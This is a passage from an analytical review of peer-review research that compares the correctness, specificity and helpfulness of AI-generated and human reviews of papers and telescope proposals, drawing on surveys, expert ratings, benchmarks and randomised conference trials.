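| Statement about the review | Mainly about | Better reviews | Difference in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately identified technical errors | Correctness | AI | 0.67 |
| Made technical errors itself | Correctness | Human | 0.22 |
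| Made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Correctness | Human | 0.11 |
| Was thorough | Detail | AI | 0.48 |
| Gave useful suggestions on research design | Detail | AI | 0.49 |
| Gave useful suggestions on presentation | Detail | AI | 0.54 |
| Overemphasised minor issues | Detail | Human | 0.38 |

The AI reviews thus seemed more thorough and better at finding errors, but also more likely to contain errors. Both can be true because a reviewer who makes more comments has more chances to find real faults and to allege false ones. Respondents judged whole reviews, so we can't tell whether individual AI comments were more or less likely to be correct than human ones, or whether more detailed comments were more often correct.

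The written answers suggest a similar trade-off. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to sort the themes in 320 of them. The most common praise was that the AI turned criticisms into actionable suggestions for revision, and the most common complaint was that it judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Factual errors and misreadings were also among the five most common complaints. One author praised the review's "highly actionable suggestions" but said it sometimes resembled an exhaustive checklist, without judging which issues mattered most to the paper.

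The overall averages may overstate the AI's advantage because they combine authors and committee members in different proportions. Committee members gave 71% of the responses about AI reviews, whereas authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews. If authors judge all reviews more harshly, the human reviews would look worse even if they were equally good. Biswas and colleagues also compared the reviews within each group and found that authors preferred the AI more strongly than committee members did.

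Authors may have favored the AI reviews for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the comments. The AI gave no scores or recommendations, and everyone knew which review it had written. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first phase received the survey together with the decision, so they may have resented the human reviewers but not the AI. Resentment can't fully explain the ratings, though, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

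### Comments on telescope proposals

Astronomers have collected large numbers of ratings of human reviews from people who also have a stake in the outcome. Observatories receive far more proposals for telescope time than they can accept. In distributed peer review, each team that submits a proposal also reviews several from other teams. In these studies, a "comment" is a reviewer's whole text on a proposal. It is often only a few sentences long, but it may contain several review comments in the sense used so far.

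*Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,497 proposals to ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. For 670 of these, proposers rated the review comments they received. Proposers rated 73% of the comments very or somewhat helpful and 24% inaccurate or not helpful.

Longer comments got better ratings. Proposers considered most comments under 200 characters, about two short sentences, inaccurate or unhelpful, compared with 18% of the longest comments. Length is only a proxy for specificity, since comments of any length can be vague or name the exact error. The survey also put inaccurate and unhelpful comments in the same category, so we can't tell how many of that 18% were inaccurate rather than unhelpful.

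The true link between length and helpfulness may be stronger than the raw ratings suggest. Reviewers wrote their longest comments on the proposals they ranked lowest, and proposers gave worse ratings to comments that came with a low rank. Comparing long and short comments with the same rank would remove this effect. Even then, longer comments might get better ratings only because careful reviewers write more, so an experiment that varied only the length would be more informative.

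ALMA's earlier expert panels discussed the proposals and sent each proposer a single agreed report. Proposers called these reports fully accurate two to three times as often as they did the comments from the newer distributed review, but they were also several times more likely to say that the reports would not help them improve future proposals. This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, because a panel that has to agree may leave out risky but useful remarks. However, each proposer in distributed review received about ten comments instead of one report, which makes it more likely that at least one was wrong and at least one was helpful.

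### Experts wrote more helpful comments

In 2018 the European Southern Observatory ran a smaller trial with 172 volunteers, whose reviews had no effect on who got telescope time. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) reports that experts very rarely wrote unhelpful comments, while non-experts very rarely wrote very helpful ones. The pattern was similar whether the reviewers rated their own expertise or a computer program estimated it.

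At ALMA, experts and reviewers with some knowledge of the topic got similar ratings, but reviewers who said they had little or no knowledge were more likely to write an inaccurate comment than a helpful one. We would expect this if uninformed reviewers have to guess. It suggests that a reviewer's knowledge predicts a sound comment better than the comment's length does.

If experts also write more specifically, their expertise could make specific comments correct more often, as careful reading could. Neither group of researchers rated the comments for specificity, so the trials can't show whether this happened. The trials do give conferences a reason to choose reviewers who know the topic before asking them for more detail.

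### What authors can judge and what biases them

Authors are especially good at recognising factual mistakes about their own work. They also know about unpublished checks and failed attempts that an outside expert could not see. When an author says that a comment found a real bug, this is strong evidence that the comment is correct, because authors have little reason to invent mistakes in their own paper.

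Authors' rejections of comments are weaker evidence, because authors want their work to succeed. At ALMA, proposers preferred comments that came with a good rank. In the European trial, proposers saw which quarter of the ranking they were in before they rated the comments, and those in the bottom quarter rarely called a comment very helpful. No telescope time depended on that trial, so disappointment alone may have lowered the ratings. Reviewers may also have had less helpful advice to give on weak proposals, and the ratings alone don't show how much each effect contributed.

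Authors also seem to accept suggestions more readily than criticism. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback from 38 sessions in which researchers uploaded manuscripts to an AI reviewer from Sakana AI and could mark whether they agreed with each comment.

| Part of the review | Comments users responded to | Share they agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths | 90 | 92% |
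| Questions | 68 | 79% |
| To-do list | 107 | 78% |
| Weaknesses | 82 | 68% |

The to-do list contained the most actionable comments, and users agreed with more of its comments than of the weaknesses. This doesn't prove the actionable comments were more often correct. An author can agree with "report the variance across runs" just by thinking it a good idea, but has to admit a fault to agree with a weakness. The difference in agreement is also small enough to be due to chance.

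Teo and colleagues report that users found more critical reviews less helpful (correlation −0.29), which they describe as a preference for constructive criticism. The correlation is weak and the sample is small, and harsh reviews may simply have contained more mistakes. But if users dislike criticism itself, training a reviewer on their ratings will make it gentler without necessarily making it more accurate.

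Authors' reluctance to admit serious faults could also make specific comments seem correct more often than general ones when they are not. In an invented example, 100 specific comments address details and 100 general comments address the framing of papers, and 60 in each group are true. Authors reject all the false comments. They accept 90% of the true comments on details, which are easy to fix, but only 60% of the true comments on framing. They therefore call 54 of the specific comments and 36 of the general ones correct. The odds ratio is about 2.1, not far below *MARG*'s 2.9, although both groups are equally correct.

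Nobody knows how large this bias is in the surveys. It is probably smallest for comments on facts anyone can check and largest for comments like the one on the extra twenty minutes of reading, where agreeing would mean giving up the paper's conclusion. Outside specialists, such as the 45 scientists who judged comments for Kim and colleagues, have less at stake, but they have to work out from the manuscript what its authors already know.

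## Expert checks of individual comments and rulings by area chairs

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate the correctness, significance and evidence of 2,960 comments on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours on the task.

### AI comments with quotations attached

The human comments came from the journals' first-round reviews, which the publishers had released. The AI comments came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model could open the paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. It wrote at most five comments per paper and had to include quotations in every comment, with several sentences explaining each quotation. So every AI comment was grounded and supported, at least in form.

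The table gives averages over papers. Significance is scored from 0 to 2, and the last two columns leave out comments that the experts judged incorrect.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Evidence sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% |

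All three AI reviewers were correct significantly less often than the top-rated human. They were correct slightly more often than the lowest-rated human, but those differences could be due to chance. Quoting evidence did not guarantee that a comment was correct. In 211 of 1,377 individual ratings of AI comments (15%), the experts called the comment incorrect, although every one of those comments included quotations.

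The top-rated human reviewer was a high standard. For each paper, the expert chose that reviewer after rating all the comments, so a reviewer with many correct comments was more likely to be chosen.

The comparison of significance favours the AI reviewers for a different reason. They were told to report only significant problems, most important first, and to stop at five. The human reviewers had no limit, and one of them made 72 comments on a single paper. A reviewer who lists every typo after the main objections will have a lower average significance than one who leaves the typos out, even if both found the same serious faults. The limit therefore probably raised the AI reviewers' average, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the AI.

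60.0% of GPT-5.2's comments were correct, significant and well evidenced, compared with 48.2% of the top-rated human's. So an author with time for only a few comments might do better with GPT-5.2's, despite their higher error rate.

### How often two experts agreed

For 27 of the papers, a second expert independently rated the same 908 comments. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be very low when nearly all the answers are the same, so Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less affected by this.

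| Judgement | Experts agreed | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or not | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Significance, three levels | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Evidence sufficient or not | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The agreement on correctness looks high, mainly because the experts called most comments correct. They agreed much less about which comments were wrong. Suppose each expert calls a share $q$ of the comments incorrect, and the two disagree about a share $d$. Then the chance that the second expert also rejects a comment that the first has rejected is

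$$\frac{q - d/2}{q}$$

Here $d$ is 14.2%, and the published kappa implies that $q$ is about 11% if both experts rejected the same number of comments. The result is about 36%, so in most cases where one expert called a comment incorrect, the other called it correct.

The same calculation gives about 54% for AI comments and 21% for human ones. These shares are rough, and Kim and colleagues don't report them. Still, the gap fits the idea that specific claims are easier to check, because each AI comment stated one main point and quoted the passages behind it. The AI's mistakes may also have been more obvious. Experts can easily agree that a reviewer missed a page of the methods section, but they may disagree about a human reviewer's doubtful opinion on novelty. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare versions of the same comments with and without the quoted passages.

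The weak agreement between experts also makes the differences between reviewers less reliable. The gap of six to ten percentage points between the AI reviewers and the top-rated human depends on the "incorrect" label, which a second expert often would not have given. Random errors by the experts would mostly obscure such differences rather than reverse them. But the AI comments had a distinctive format, so an expert who distrusts AI may have rejected doubtful ones more readily.

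### A detailed comment that was false

The experts could add remarks in their own words. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 remarks about the AI reviewers' weaknesses into 16 groups. The five largest are listed below.

| Weakness | Remarks |
|---|---|
| Ignored what is normal in the field | 54 |
| Made excessive or out-of-scope demands | 46 |
| Called something missing that the paper contains | 37 |
| Repeated the other AI reviewers | 28 |
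| Was vague or wordy, without a usable recommendation | 24 |

These are counts of remarks, not of incorrect comments. An expert could attach a remark to a comment they had rated correct, or rate a comment incorrect without explaining why. So 37 remarks about supposedly missing material do not mean that only 37 comments had this fault.

One of those 37 remarks concerned a paper that projected future air pollution in China. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the authors had ignored a known problem with CMIP6, a set of climate models that tends to underestimate fine-particle pollution in heavily polluted regions. It quoted the sentence explaining how the authors calculated future concentrations and said the uncorrected bias could distort their projections.

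The comment was specific, described a real problem with these models, and implied an obvious fix, but the authors had already made it. The expert pointed to lines 489–496 and Equation 5, where the authors adjusted the modelled concentrations to match measurements from 2012 to 2017.

The quotation was genuine but could not support the claim. A reviewer must read everything to show that something is missing, and quoting one sentence only shows that the reviewer read that sentence. Kim and colleagues think such errors occur because, when an AI reviewer has read too much to keep in memory, the software summarises earlier material and loses details. This is plausible, but they did not test it by giving the same model a shorter paper or a larger memory.

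The false comment on starting scores in the reading-app example has the same form, and a chair could refute either comment quickly by finding the right passage. The air-quality passage was only a few lines long, and manuscripts in that study averaged 8,820 words. A chair who looked only at the sentence Claude had quoted would have found nothing wrong with the comment.

### Correct comments that did not help

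The two largest groups of remarks mostly concern a different failure. Kim and colleagues report that the AI usually got the technical content right in these cases but misjudged how much it mattered.

For example, GPT-5.2 wrote a comment criticising a particle-physics paper for omitting the fixed parameters and software needed to repeat the analysis. The comment quoted the passage describing these parameters and requested their values and a compact description of the statistical model. The expert confirmed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant. The experiment took place at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, where research teams keep this material internally and nobody expects them to publish it with each paper.

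This comment would score well on specificity and actionability based on its wording, and its factual claim was true. But it was not useful, because the authors had no reason to do what GPT-5.2 asked. A reviewer needs to know the field to recognise this, and the quotation and proposed remedy don't show whether the reviewer has that knowledge.

Detailed checking was also useful for a paper that introduced a way to represent the quantum state of a solid with a neural network. GPT-5.2 compared the formula in the text with the authors' algorithm and code and found that readers could not tell which version of the formula the authors had used. The expert was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read the code, and said they don't regularly do so themselves because it takes too long. Of 132 remarks on the strengths of AI reviewers, 28 were about inspecting code and 45 were about checking statistics and methods.

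The detail in this comment came from extra checking, which fits the argument that detail can signal careful reading. But a quotation in an AI comment is only a weak sign of such checking when the instructions require one every time. In the air-quality case, Claude included the required quotation but did not take account of the part of the paper that mattered.

### Two limits of the evidence ratings

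We can't tell from the study how often well-evidenced comments are false, because the experts rated evidence only for comments they had already judged correct. Out of 100 comments by GPT-5.2, for example, 86 would be correct. If we ignore the rule that a comment must also be at least marginally significant to have its evidence rated, about 83 of those 86 would have sufficient evidence. The experts would not have rated the evidence for the 14 false ones.

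If none of the false comments had convincing evidence, every well-evidenced comment would be correct. If all 14 did, 83 of the 97 well-evidenced comments would be correct, or 86%, the same rate as for GPT-5.2's comments overall. The published ratings are consistent with both, so a chair can't tell from them whether convincing evidence guarantees that a comment is correct or makes it no more likely to be.

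Kim and colleagues' rule is sensible because an expert who knows that a claim is false can hardly call its evidence sufficient. But chairs and authors often see the evidence before they know whether the claim is true. A second group could rate how well supported each comment seems without knowing the experts' verdicts. Comparing those ratings with the verdicts the study already has could show how much the evidence should persuade chairs and authors.

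The other difficulty is that the definition of correctness also requires clear wording. If researchers rated these comments for specificity and found that the specific ones were more often correct, part of the link could come from the definition.

The definition can also count against detailed comments. The instructions told experts to choose "Not Correct" if they had "any slight doubt" about any aspect of the main point, and a main point with three claims gives them more to doubt than a main point with one. The rule penalises both vagueness and extra claims, and the study doesn't show which penalty is larger.

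### Finding the same passage but a different fault

Kim and colleagues also compared the reviewers' criticisms. They used a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether two comments were about the same part of the paper and, if so, whether they made the same criticism.

| Compared with one human reviewer's comments | Same part of the paper | Same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human reviewer | 43.8% | 25.8% |
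| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers together | 83.0% | 46.3% |

An AI reviewer was much more likely than a second human reviewer to comment on the same part of the paper as the first, but hardly more likely to make the same criticism. It is therefore easier to comment on the right passage than to agree on what is wrong with it. The AI's criticisms could still be correct, because one table can have several faults.

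About a quarter of the AI comments matched no comment in any human review. The experts judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of the AI comments that did match a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. Matching a human comment was therefore a poor guide to whether an AI comment was correct. It was a slightly better guide to importance, since 63.5% of the correct matched comments and 57.6% of the correct unmatched ones got the highest rating for significance.

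### Replacing the experts with a language model

Repeating the study for every new AI reviewer would be expensive, so Kim and colleagues built PeerReview Bench, a test on 78 of the papers in which a language model judges the comments in place of the experts. For precision, a comment counts as valid only if the model judges it correct, significant and well evidenced. Recall is measured against the faults raised in human comments that two experts judged to meet all three standards.

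GPT-5.4 had the highest precision of the twelve models tested, 93.8%, but its recall was only 26.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 had a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 38.4%. A reviewer can therefore make very few bad comments and still miss most of what good human reviewers notice. However, Kim and colleagues allowed only five comments per paper in these runs. When they raised the limit to fifteen, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 42.3% and its precision to 95.5%, so at least for this model, covering more did not make the comments worse.

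These scores depend on the judge's accuracy. On the 908 comments with two expert ratings, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts about correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. But the experts rated about 88% of all the comments in the study correct, so a judge that accepted every comment would have done about as well. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model can recognise a false comment. Kim and colleagues also report that the AI judge was too lenient towards technically detailed comments, which is worrying because the reviewers it judges supply detail by default.

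### Deficient sentences and false premises

Two earlier projects looked at smaller pieces of reviews. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) introduced ReviewCritique, for which 40 researchers in natural language processing marked each deficient sentence in a set of reviews. All of them had published several papers in leading venues and had reviewed extensively. They first read the submission, the reviews, the authors' replies and the meta-review.

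Experts marked 6.3% of segments in human reviews as deficient (713 of 11,376), compared with 14.0% in AI reviews (225 of 1,611). Language models were much weaker then than they are today, so the AI figure is mainly of historical interest.

These rates are lower than the error rates in the *Nature* study, but they measure something different. Many sentences in a review are summary or praise, which lowers the share of deficient ones. But a deficient sentence need not be false. According to *AAAR-1.0* (2024), which reused the dataset to test language models, a segment could be deficient because it was too subjective or contained factual errors. A dismissal that would fit any paper could therefore be deficient without making a checkable claim. To find out whether specific sentences are more often true, a researcher would first have to separate the two kinds of deficiency.

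Ryu and colleagues went further with ReviewScore and checked the premises behind each criticism. According to Kim and colleagues, the dataset has 657 review points, made up of 422 arguments, 92 bare claims and 143 questions. Fifteen graduate students in AI judged 1,748 premises, or about four per argument if most of the premises belong to the arguments.

About one in four questions was misinformed because the paper already answered it. The air-quality comment had the same problem. Questions are often highly actionable, since authors usually know how to answer them, but here actionable requests were often unnecessary because the authors had already met them.

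Criticisms may be wrong partly because they rest on several premises. If an argument has four independent premises, each 96% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is about 15%. That is close to the 15.2% of criticisms that Ryu and colleagues' annotators judged misinformed. The comparison is only rough, because real premises are not independent or equally likely to be false.

### Area chairs as judges of correctness

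Checking individual comments takes a lot of experts' time, but many conferences already have area chairs who weigh the reviews. *AAAR-1.0* describes the area chair's job as finding the unreliable parts of each review and deciding on the basis of the rest. If chairs do this well, their meta-reviews could show which comments were right without additional expert checks.

Deng and colleagues used meta-reviews in this way to build CoCoReviewBench from 3,900 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. They used language models to split the reviews into about 135,000 single opinions, match them with the authors' replies and look for disputes. When an author said that a reviewer was wrong, or two reviewers contradicted each other, Deng and colleagues used another model to judge from the meta-review which side the chair had supported. They labelled the losing comment incorrect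 and removed it from the reference comments.

| Dispute | Papers with a comment labelled incorrect | Reviews with a comment labelled incorrect | Accuracy of the labels in a human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between reviewers | 22.1% | 7.6% | 81.4% |
| Between reviewer and author | 75.7% | 36.8% | 66.8% |

Doctoral students in machine learning checked the models' labels on 50 papers. By the students' standard, the labels for disputes with authors were 79.8% accurate on accepted papers but only 50.0% accurate on rejected ones, which is no better than chance because the models had to choose between two sides.

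Deng and colleagues blame the students more than the labels. They argue that a negative meta-review made the students side with the reviewer, even where the author had refuted a criticism. In one of their examples, a reviewer doubted that a method for analysing networks was new, because an older family of methods supposedly had the same mathematical property. The authors explained why it did not. The chair did not settle the dispute, and recommended rejection mainly because the paper was unclear and badly written.

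This example may show that the students were biased, but it also shows a problem with using the chair as the judge. A chair has to justify one decision and can do so without ruling on every disagreement. When the meta-review doesn't address a disagreement, the model and the students have no ruling to follow and must guess from the overall tone or judge the science themselves.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that meta-reviews are only a coarse guide. They had a language model rate the meta-reviews from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For papers with at least five comments labelled incorrect, the meta-reviews averaged 3.60 for stating a clear position on the main dispute but 2.85 for covering the major disputed points. For papers with fewer, the averages were 3.32 and 2.58.

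### A chair's support for a general point

Meta-reviews are also usually less detailed than the comments they summarise, which is a problem for research on specificity. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) used them as the expert reference for 14,922 submissions, but found that they left out some details. It therefore took each strength or weakness from the meta-review and added detail from the individual reviews.

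This makes the reference more informative, but the chair may never have checked the added detail. In the reading-app example, a chair might write that the reviewers had "concerns about the statistical analysis in Table 2". This could refer to the correct comment on standard errors or the false one on starting scores. A researcher who filled in the details from the false comment would make it look as if the chair had approved it.

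Authors' choices about which comments to dispute can also distort a comparison of specific and general comments. Deng and colleagues found that disputes with authors mostly concerned experiments, methods and comparisons with earlier work. Authors can refute a specific claim about an experiment by pointing to a line in the paper. They may not bother to dispute a vague remark, or may find nothing definite in it to dispute. If so, a larger share of false specific comments than of false vague ones would be labelled "incorrect", and specific comments would seem less reliable, relative to vague ones, than they are.

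Authors' politeness can also hide reviewers' errors. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* does not use authors' replies to identify deficient comments, partly because authors sometimes give way to satisfy a reviewer who is wrong. They may do so most often when the request is actionable and easy, since running an unnecessary test takes an afternoon and arguing about it may annoy the person who scores the paper. If so, specific, actionable comments would seem more reliable than they are. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is stronger.

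For a closer look at how reviewers go wrong, Deng and colleagues examined 50 disputes that people had labelled. They found three causes:

- **Misunderstanding:** one reviewer treated a paper's contribution as a small variation on existing components, and the chair later accepted the authors' explanation of what was new.
- **Missed detail:** another asked for information that was already in the submission.
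- **Mistaken assumption about other work:** a third said that a paper's theorems followed from standard techniques in particular earlier papers. The authors replied that these results did not appear in the literature, and the chair accepted that the method was new.

The last reviewer was specific and named the earlier work that supposedly contained the idea, but checking this novelty claim meant reading those papers. Such detail helps only a chair or author who knows the literature or has time to look it up.

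### Grounding and correctness across 18 AI reviewers

Deng and colleagues then used the remaining comments to score 18 AI reviewers. A language model, GPT-5-Mini, rated them from 1 to 5 on several scales, including grounding and correctness. Like RevUtil's, this grounding scale covers specificity. To score human reviewers, the team compared one reviewer of each paper with the others.

Deng and colleagues don't report a correlation between the two scales, but one calculated from their published averages is about 0.85. It falls only to 0.80 without SEA-E-7B, a small specialised model that did very badly on both. So the reviewers that grounded their comments best usually also had the highest correctness scores.

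The table shows the human scores and some of the AI systems, including several that depart from this pattern.

| Reviewer | Grounding | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| QwQ-32B | 4.33 | 3.54 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 4.16 | 3.38 |
| DeepReviewer-7B | 3.93 | 3.33 |
| Human | 3.75 | 3.55 |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 3.23 | 3.47 |
| SEA-E-7B | 2.13 | 3.02 |

Both DeepReviewer models, which were trained to write reviews, scored higher than humans on grounding but lower on correctness. OpenReviewer-8B, another specialised model, had much lower grounding than either but higher correctness. Choosing among these three by grounding would therefore favour the two less correct models.

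The correlation may mostly reflect general ability, since large, capable models tend to do well on both scales. Among seven systems that don't reason step by step before answering (leaving out SEA-E-7B), the correlation is close to zero. Seven systems with similar scores can't rule out a link, but the result shows that the overall correlation depends heavily on comparing strong systems with weak ones.

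Every model also occasionally criticised figures, although Deng and colleagues had given the models only text. DeepReviewer-14B, for example, wrote that Figure 8 lacked clear axis labels. Such comments were rare, fewer than one for every 20 papers, and they might be true by luck. But they show that a model can refer precisely to something it has not seen.

### What the correctness scores measured

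The correctness scale measures agreement with the human comments that remained after filtering, without checking the AI comments against the paper. In the *Nature* study, AI comments with no human counterpart were about as likely to be correct as those with one. Deng and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing comments only within categories that the human reviewers covered, but a correct AI comment on an experiment may still get a low score if the humans criticised a different aspect of that experiment.

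They also used the comments they had labelled incorrect as the reference. Human reviewers agreed with these much less than with the correct ones, scoring 3.08 instead of 3.55. GPT-5.2 agreed with both almost equally, scoring 3.80 against the incorrect comments and 3.89 against the correct ones. Deng and colleagues see this as a sign that AI reviewers may repeat human errors. Alternatively, the judge may give credit for discussing the same topic in detail, whether or not the criticism is right. Some of the comments labelled incorrect were probably also right, given the results of the human check of the labels.

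The choice of reference comments may favour detailed AI comments. When several correct opinions addressed the same point, Deng and colleagues kept the longest, because it usually had the fullest justification. A detailed AI comment can match more of that reference than a short one can.

The same model scored comments on both scales, so its score on one could have affected its score on the other. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues compared AI comments in categories that the human reference covered with comments in categories it did not. Comments in the uncovered categories scored 0.27 lower on correctness, as we would expect of a scale based on agreement. They also scored 0.23 lower on grounding, which should not depend on what the human reviewers wrote. Those comments may have been less well grounded. If not, the judge marked them down partly because they disagreed with the reference,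 and the same tendency would inflate the correlation between the two scales. The judge, GPT-5-Mini, was also one of the reviewers, and it and the related GPT-5.2 came first and second on correctness.

Even without these problems, the correlation would only compare whole systems. GPT-5.2 could be the best-grounded and most correct reviewer even if its false comments were as well grounded as its true ones. D'Arcy and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing comments within each system, though their study was much smaller.

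## Experiments that change a review's length or specificity

The link that D'Arcy and colleagues found between specificity and accuracy may arise because an AI reviewer writes more precisely about what it has understood, so it doesn't show that detail makes a comment more accurate. To separate detail from understanding, researchers have to change the amount of detail and decide at random who gets the changed version, so that careful and careless reviewers end up in both groups about equally often. *The present and future of peer review* explains that randomisation largely removes such confounding, although the participants may be unusual and may behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

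Researchers have run two large trials of this kind at machine-learning conferences. One lengthened reviews without adding criticism, and the other prompted reviewers to be more specific.

### Longer reviews with nothing added

Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, ran their trial at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. They took ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each by hand. They added length by repeating the reviewer's summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract, and writing out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words.

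The raters were 458 people who had reviewed or chaired other papers at the conference. Each received a paper with either the short or the long version of one of its reviews, and rated that review. Nobody told them that the trial was about length.

The long versions averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale of overall quality, and the short ones averaged 3.73. The raters also scored four criteria on five-point scales. The last column of the table shows the chance that a rating of a review's long version was higher than a rating of its short version. Ties count as half, so 50% would mean that length made no difference.

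| What raters scored | Average gain from padding | Chance that the long version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.56 | 64% |
| Covers all required aspects | 0.83 | 71% |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 | 60% |
| Supports its evaluations | 0.31 | 59% |
| Shows understanding of the paper | 0.25 | 57% |

All five gains were statistically significant. A longer review may seem to cover more, but raters also scored its criticisms as better supported, even though repeating a summary adds no support. The raters' general impression probably influenced their ratings on the separate criteria, as it may have done in D'Arcy and colleagues' study.

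The trial also suggests that at least some of the telescope proposers' preference for longer comments could be for length itself. But the effect was modest, with nearly triple the text gaining about half a point. The estimate comes from only ten reviews, and the published confidence intervals reflect differences between raters, not between reviews.

The padding made the reviews longer but not more specific. None of it identified a passage or described a fault, so a rater could not have refuted it. Invented details about Table 2 might impress raters more than a copied abstract, or less if they checked the table.

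### How reliable ratings of reviews are

Goldberg and colleagues also collected 24,638 ratings of 9,870 ordinary reviews, including ratings by the papers' authors. Authors rated reviews that recommended acceptance higher, as in the telescope studies, where the favourable reviews might really have been better. To test this, the team compared 418 pairs of ratings in which the same author had rated one favourable and one unfavourable review of the same paper. The reviews in each pair had similar lengths and had received similar ratings from non-authors.

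The authors still rated the favourable reviews 1.41 points higher, a much larger difference than padding produced. Some of this difference could arise because the authors know their papers better, rather than from bias. But the favourable reviews also scored about a point higher on each of the four criteria, which makes authors' ratings a poor basis for rewarding reviewers.

Raters also often disagreed with each other. When two people rated the same two reviews and neither gave a tie, they put the reviews in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, depending on the criterion. Random ratings would give 50%. Goldberg and colleagues described the overall scores with a simple model:

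$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that rater $j$ gives review $i$, $f_i$ is the review's quality, $b_j$ is the rater's general leniency or harshness, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is whatever remains. If the variance of quality is set to 1, the variance of leniency is about 0.45 for raters who are not authors and 0.78 for authors, and the remainder has a variance of 1.47. The share of the variation in non-authors' scores that reflects quality is therefore

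$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.45 + 1.47} \approx 0.34$$

Averaging several ratings would reduce the noise but would not remove a bias that all raters share, because the model treats whatever raters agree on as quality. If everyone likes long reviews, long reviews will have a high $f_i$.

### Asking reviewers to be more specific

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested a different change during reviewing for the ICLR 2025 conference. Its Review Feedback Agent, a system of five language models built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, read each selected review about an hour after submission. It then sent the reviewer private suggestions, which the reviewer could ignore.

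The system looked for vague or unjustified comments, requests for things already in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. Its instructions defined a specific and actionable comment as one that gives a location, states the problem explicitly, explains why it matters, and offers examples of the problem and a possible fix. The system was also instructed to leave most comments alone.

Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received suggestions. Most of the others got none because the system found nothing to improve.

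| Outcome | Feedback | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who updated their review | 26.6% of those who received suggestions | 9.4% |
| Average change in review length | +21 words | +7 words |
| Average length of authors' replies | 855 words | 807 words |
| Average length of reviewers' answers to those replies | 116 words | 110 words |
| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The feedback clearly raised the rate of updates. At least 22% of the selected group updated their reviews, a figure that assumes no updates from selected reviewers who got no suggestions. A language model estimated that reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, about two in three of those sent to reviewers who made updates. Those reviewers added 80 words on average, but they had chosen to revise, so only the 14-word difference between the randomised groups measures the effect of being selected on length.

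Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer discussions as a sign that authors could respond better to clearer comments, but authors may also have written more because they had more requests to answer. The difference in acceptance was not statistically significant, and even a significant difference would be hard to interpret. Clearer comments could raise acceptance by making false criticisms easier for authors to refute, and lower it by making true ones harder for chairs to dismiss, so the two effects would partly cancel.

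### Who judged the revised reviews

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. This is good evidence that when reviewers followed the advice, other researchers liked the revised text better.

This result is weaker evidence about the feedback as a whole, because Thakkar and colleagues picked only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The judges could also see that one version was longer. Goldberg and colleagues' trial suggests that some of the judges' preference for the revised versions came from length alone, although it doesn't show how much. A fairer test would have compared the revised versions with reviews that members of the control group had revised on their own.

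The 2025 paper reports no check of whether the reviewers' comments were correct before or after the revisions. One of the five models checked facts, but only in the system's own suggestions. So the 89% figure doesn't show that the revised reviews contained fewer false criticisms.

### More reading or more words

Three revisions that Thakkar and colleagues quote show how differently reviewers can respond to a request for detail.

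One reviewer had complained that three theorems depended on a strong assumption, without saying why this was a problem. After the feedback, the reviewer named two earlier papers that go beyond the assumption, pointed to an appendix in one of them, and asked the authors what made it hard to extend their proof. An expert can check the new version much more easily, but it also contains new claims about other people's work, any of which could be wrong.

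Another reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed out that Table 3 already gave results for a Llama 2 model, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 and a particular dataset. The revised question is better informed because the reviewer is no longer asking for something the paper contains. Showing the reviewer a passage from the paper, rather than asking for more detail, led to this improvement.

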